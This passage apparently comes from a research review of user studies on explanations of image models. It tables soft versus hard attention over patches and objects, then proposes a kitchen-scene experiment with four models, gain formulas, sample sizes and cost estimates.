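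Finding the right place was the system's main weakness. On one set of documents, it scored 0.43 for text accuracy, compared with 0.77 for an ordinary model. When Indrehus and colleagues supplied the correct box, cropping raised the score to 0.87. The predicted boxes on these documents were also about 20 times as large as the answers on average, which makes them slower to check.

### Which comparisons are missing

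Other recent user studies come close to comparing objects with heat maps, but they don't show which helps people understand a model better. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) divides an image into connected shapes instead of patches. It gives each shape a positive or negative score and a description such as "large elongated structure", which might refer to a knife. People in a user study found these explanations easy to use and preferred them to standard maps, but their preference doesn't show that they could predict what the model would do.

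In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at heat maps of images with at least two objects and named the object that the model was focusing on. The study compared two versions of each heat map and had no object-level explanations. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) covered heat maps, image parts and named concepts, and let people edit an image and watch the prediction change. The study was exploratory and used mock-up explanations, so it can't show which kind of explanation reveals more about a real model.

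The table groups the user studies by the kind of explanation people saw. In most of these studies, "soft" and "hard" describe only the explanation, because the model itself didn't use that kind of attention.

| | Soft: graded weights or scores | Hard: items in or out |
|---|---|---|
| Patches or regions | Attention maps (Ray and colleagues); Grad-CAM and BagNet (Kim and colleagues); heat maps (Colin and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues) | ProtoPNet and ProtoTree (Kim and colleagues); binary masks (Zhao and colleagues); one box on a page (Indrehus and colleagues) |
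| Objects | Object maps (Iyer and colleagues); scored shapes (Prabhakaran and colleagues) | Sets of objects from a scene graph (Tilli and Vu); sequences of slots (Teoh and colleagues) |

None of these studies compares soft with one-hot attention over the same objects, or patches with objects while keeping the attention hard. The two studies in the bottom-right cell let the model choose several objects, so nobody has tested the one-word record "knife" on people. Teoh and colleagues compared their slot-based system with heat maps, but the two differed in model, unit and type of selection.

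### An experiment that would fill the gap

The missing experiment needs one task and four models, one for each cell of the table. Computer-generated kitchens would suit this because the researchers would know every object and the correct label. In the main task, a kitchen could be labelled unsafe whenever it contains an unsheathed knife, so one object would be enough to justify the answer. A second task could depend on whether a cloth is touching a hot kettle, in which case a one-hot record would have to omit at least one of the two objects.

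All four models should use the same network to describe the items and the same predictor design. They should differ only in whether the items are patches or objects and whether the predictor receives a softmax blend or one item. The network should describe each item separately so that information doesn't mix, and the predictor should have no other access to the scene. Each scene could have nine patches or nine objects, including the background. The image generator can supply exact outlines, which keeps the errors of slot models out of the comparison. A later version could include these errors.

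The researchers could stop training each model when it reaches, say, 85% accuracy. They would then choose test scenes on which each model is right half of the time, with equal numbers of missed dangers and false alarms. Even then, one model's mistakes may be easier to guess than another's. Each model therefore needs two groups of participants, one that sees its records and one that sees only its answers:

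gain = people's accuracy with the record − people's accuracy without it

benefit of hard attention = ½[(gain for hard objects − gain for soft objects) + (gain for hard patches − gain for soft patches)]

The benefit of objects over patches has the same form, with the roles exchanged.

The study would first test whether people can learn from examples to predict the model's answers for new scenes without seeing its records, as in the study by Colin and colleagues. Some of these scenes should be edited copies in which, for example, the knife is in a sheath or has a different-coloured handle. The study would then test whether people can detect errors. They would see a crowded kitchen, the model's answer and its record for a few seconds, and judge whether the answer was right. The researchers should report results for right and wrong answers separately, because the results with error maps showed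 that people can catch more mistakes by becoming more suspicious of every answer.

Two more groups would help explain any difference. One would see only the highest-weighted item from a soft model, to test whether people benefit from hard attention itself or just from a shorter record. The other would see a randomly chosen item. The researchers could also vary how accurate the records are. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) did this with time-series heat maps, which overlapped with the true evidence by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

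The main comparison would need about 90 people in each of the eight groups, or 720 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point benefit. This assumes that people's scores would vary about as much as in the Pac-Man study. Finding out whether hard attention helps more with objects than with patches would take about four times as many people. Paying 720 people for half an hour each would cost about $4,300 at the $12 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid.
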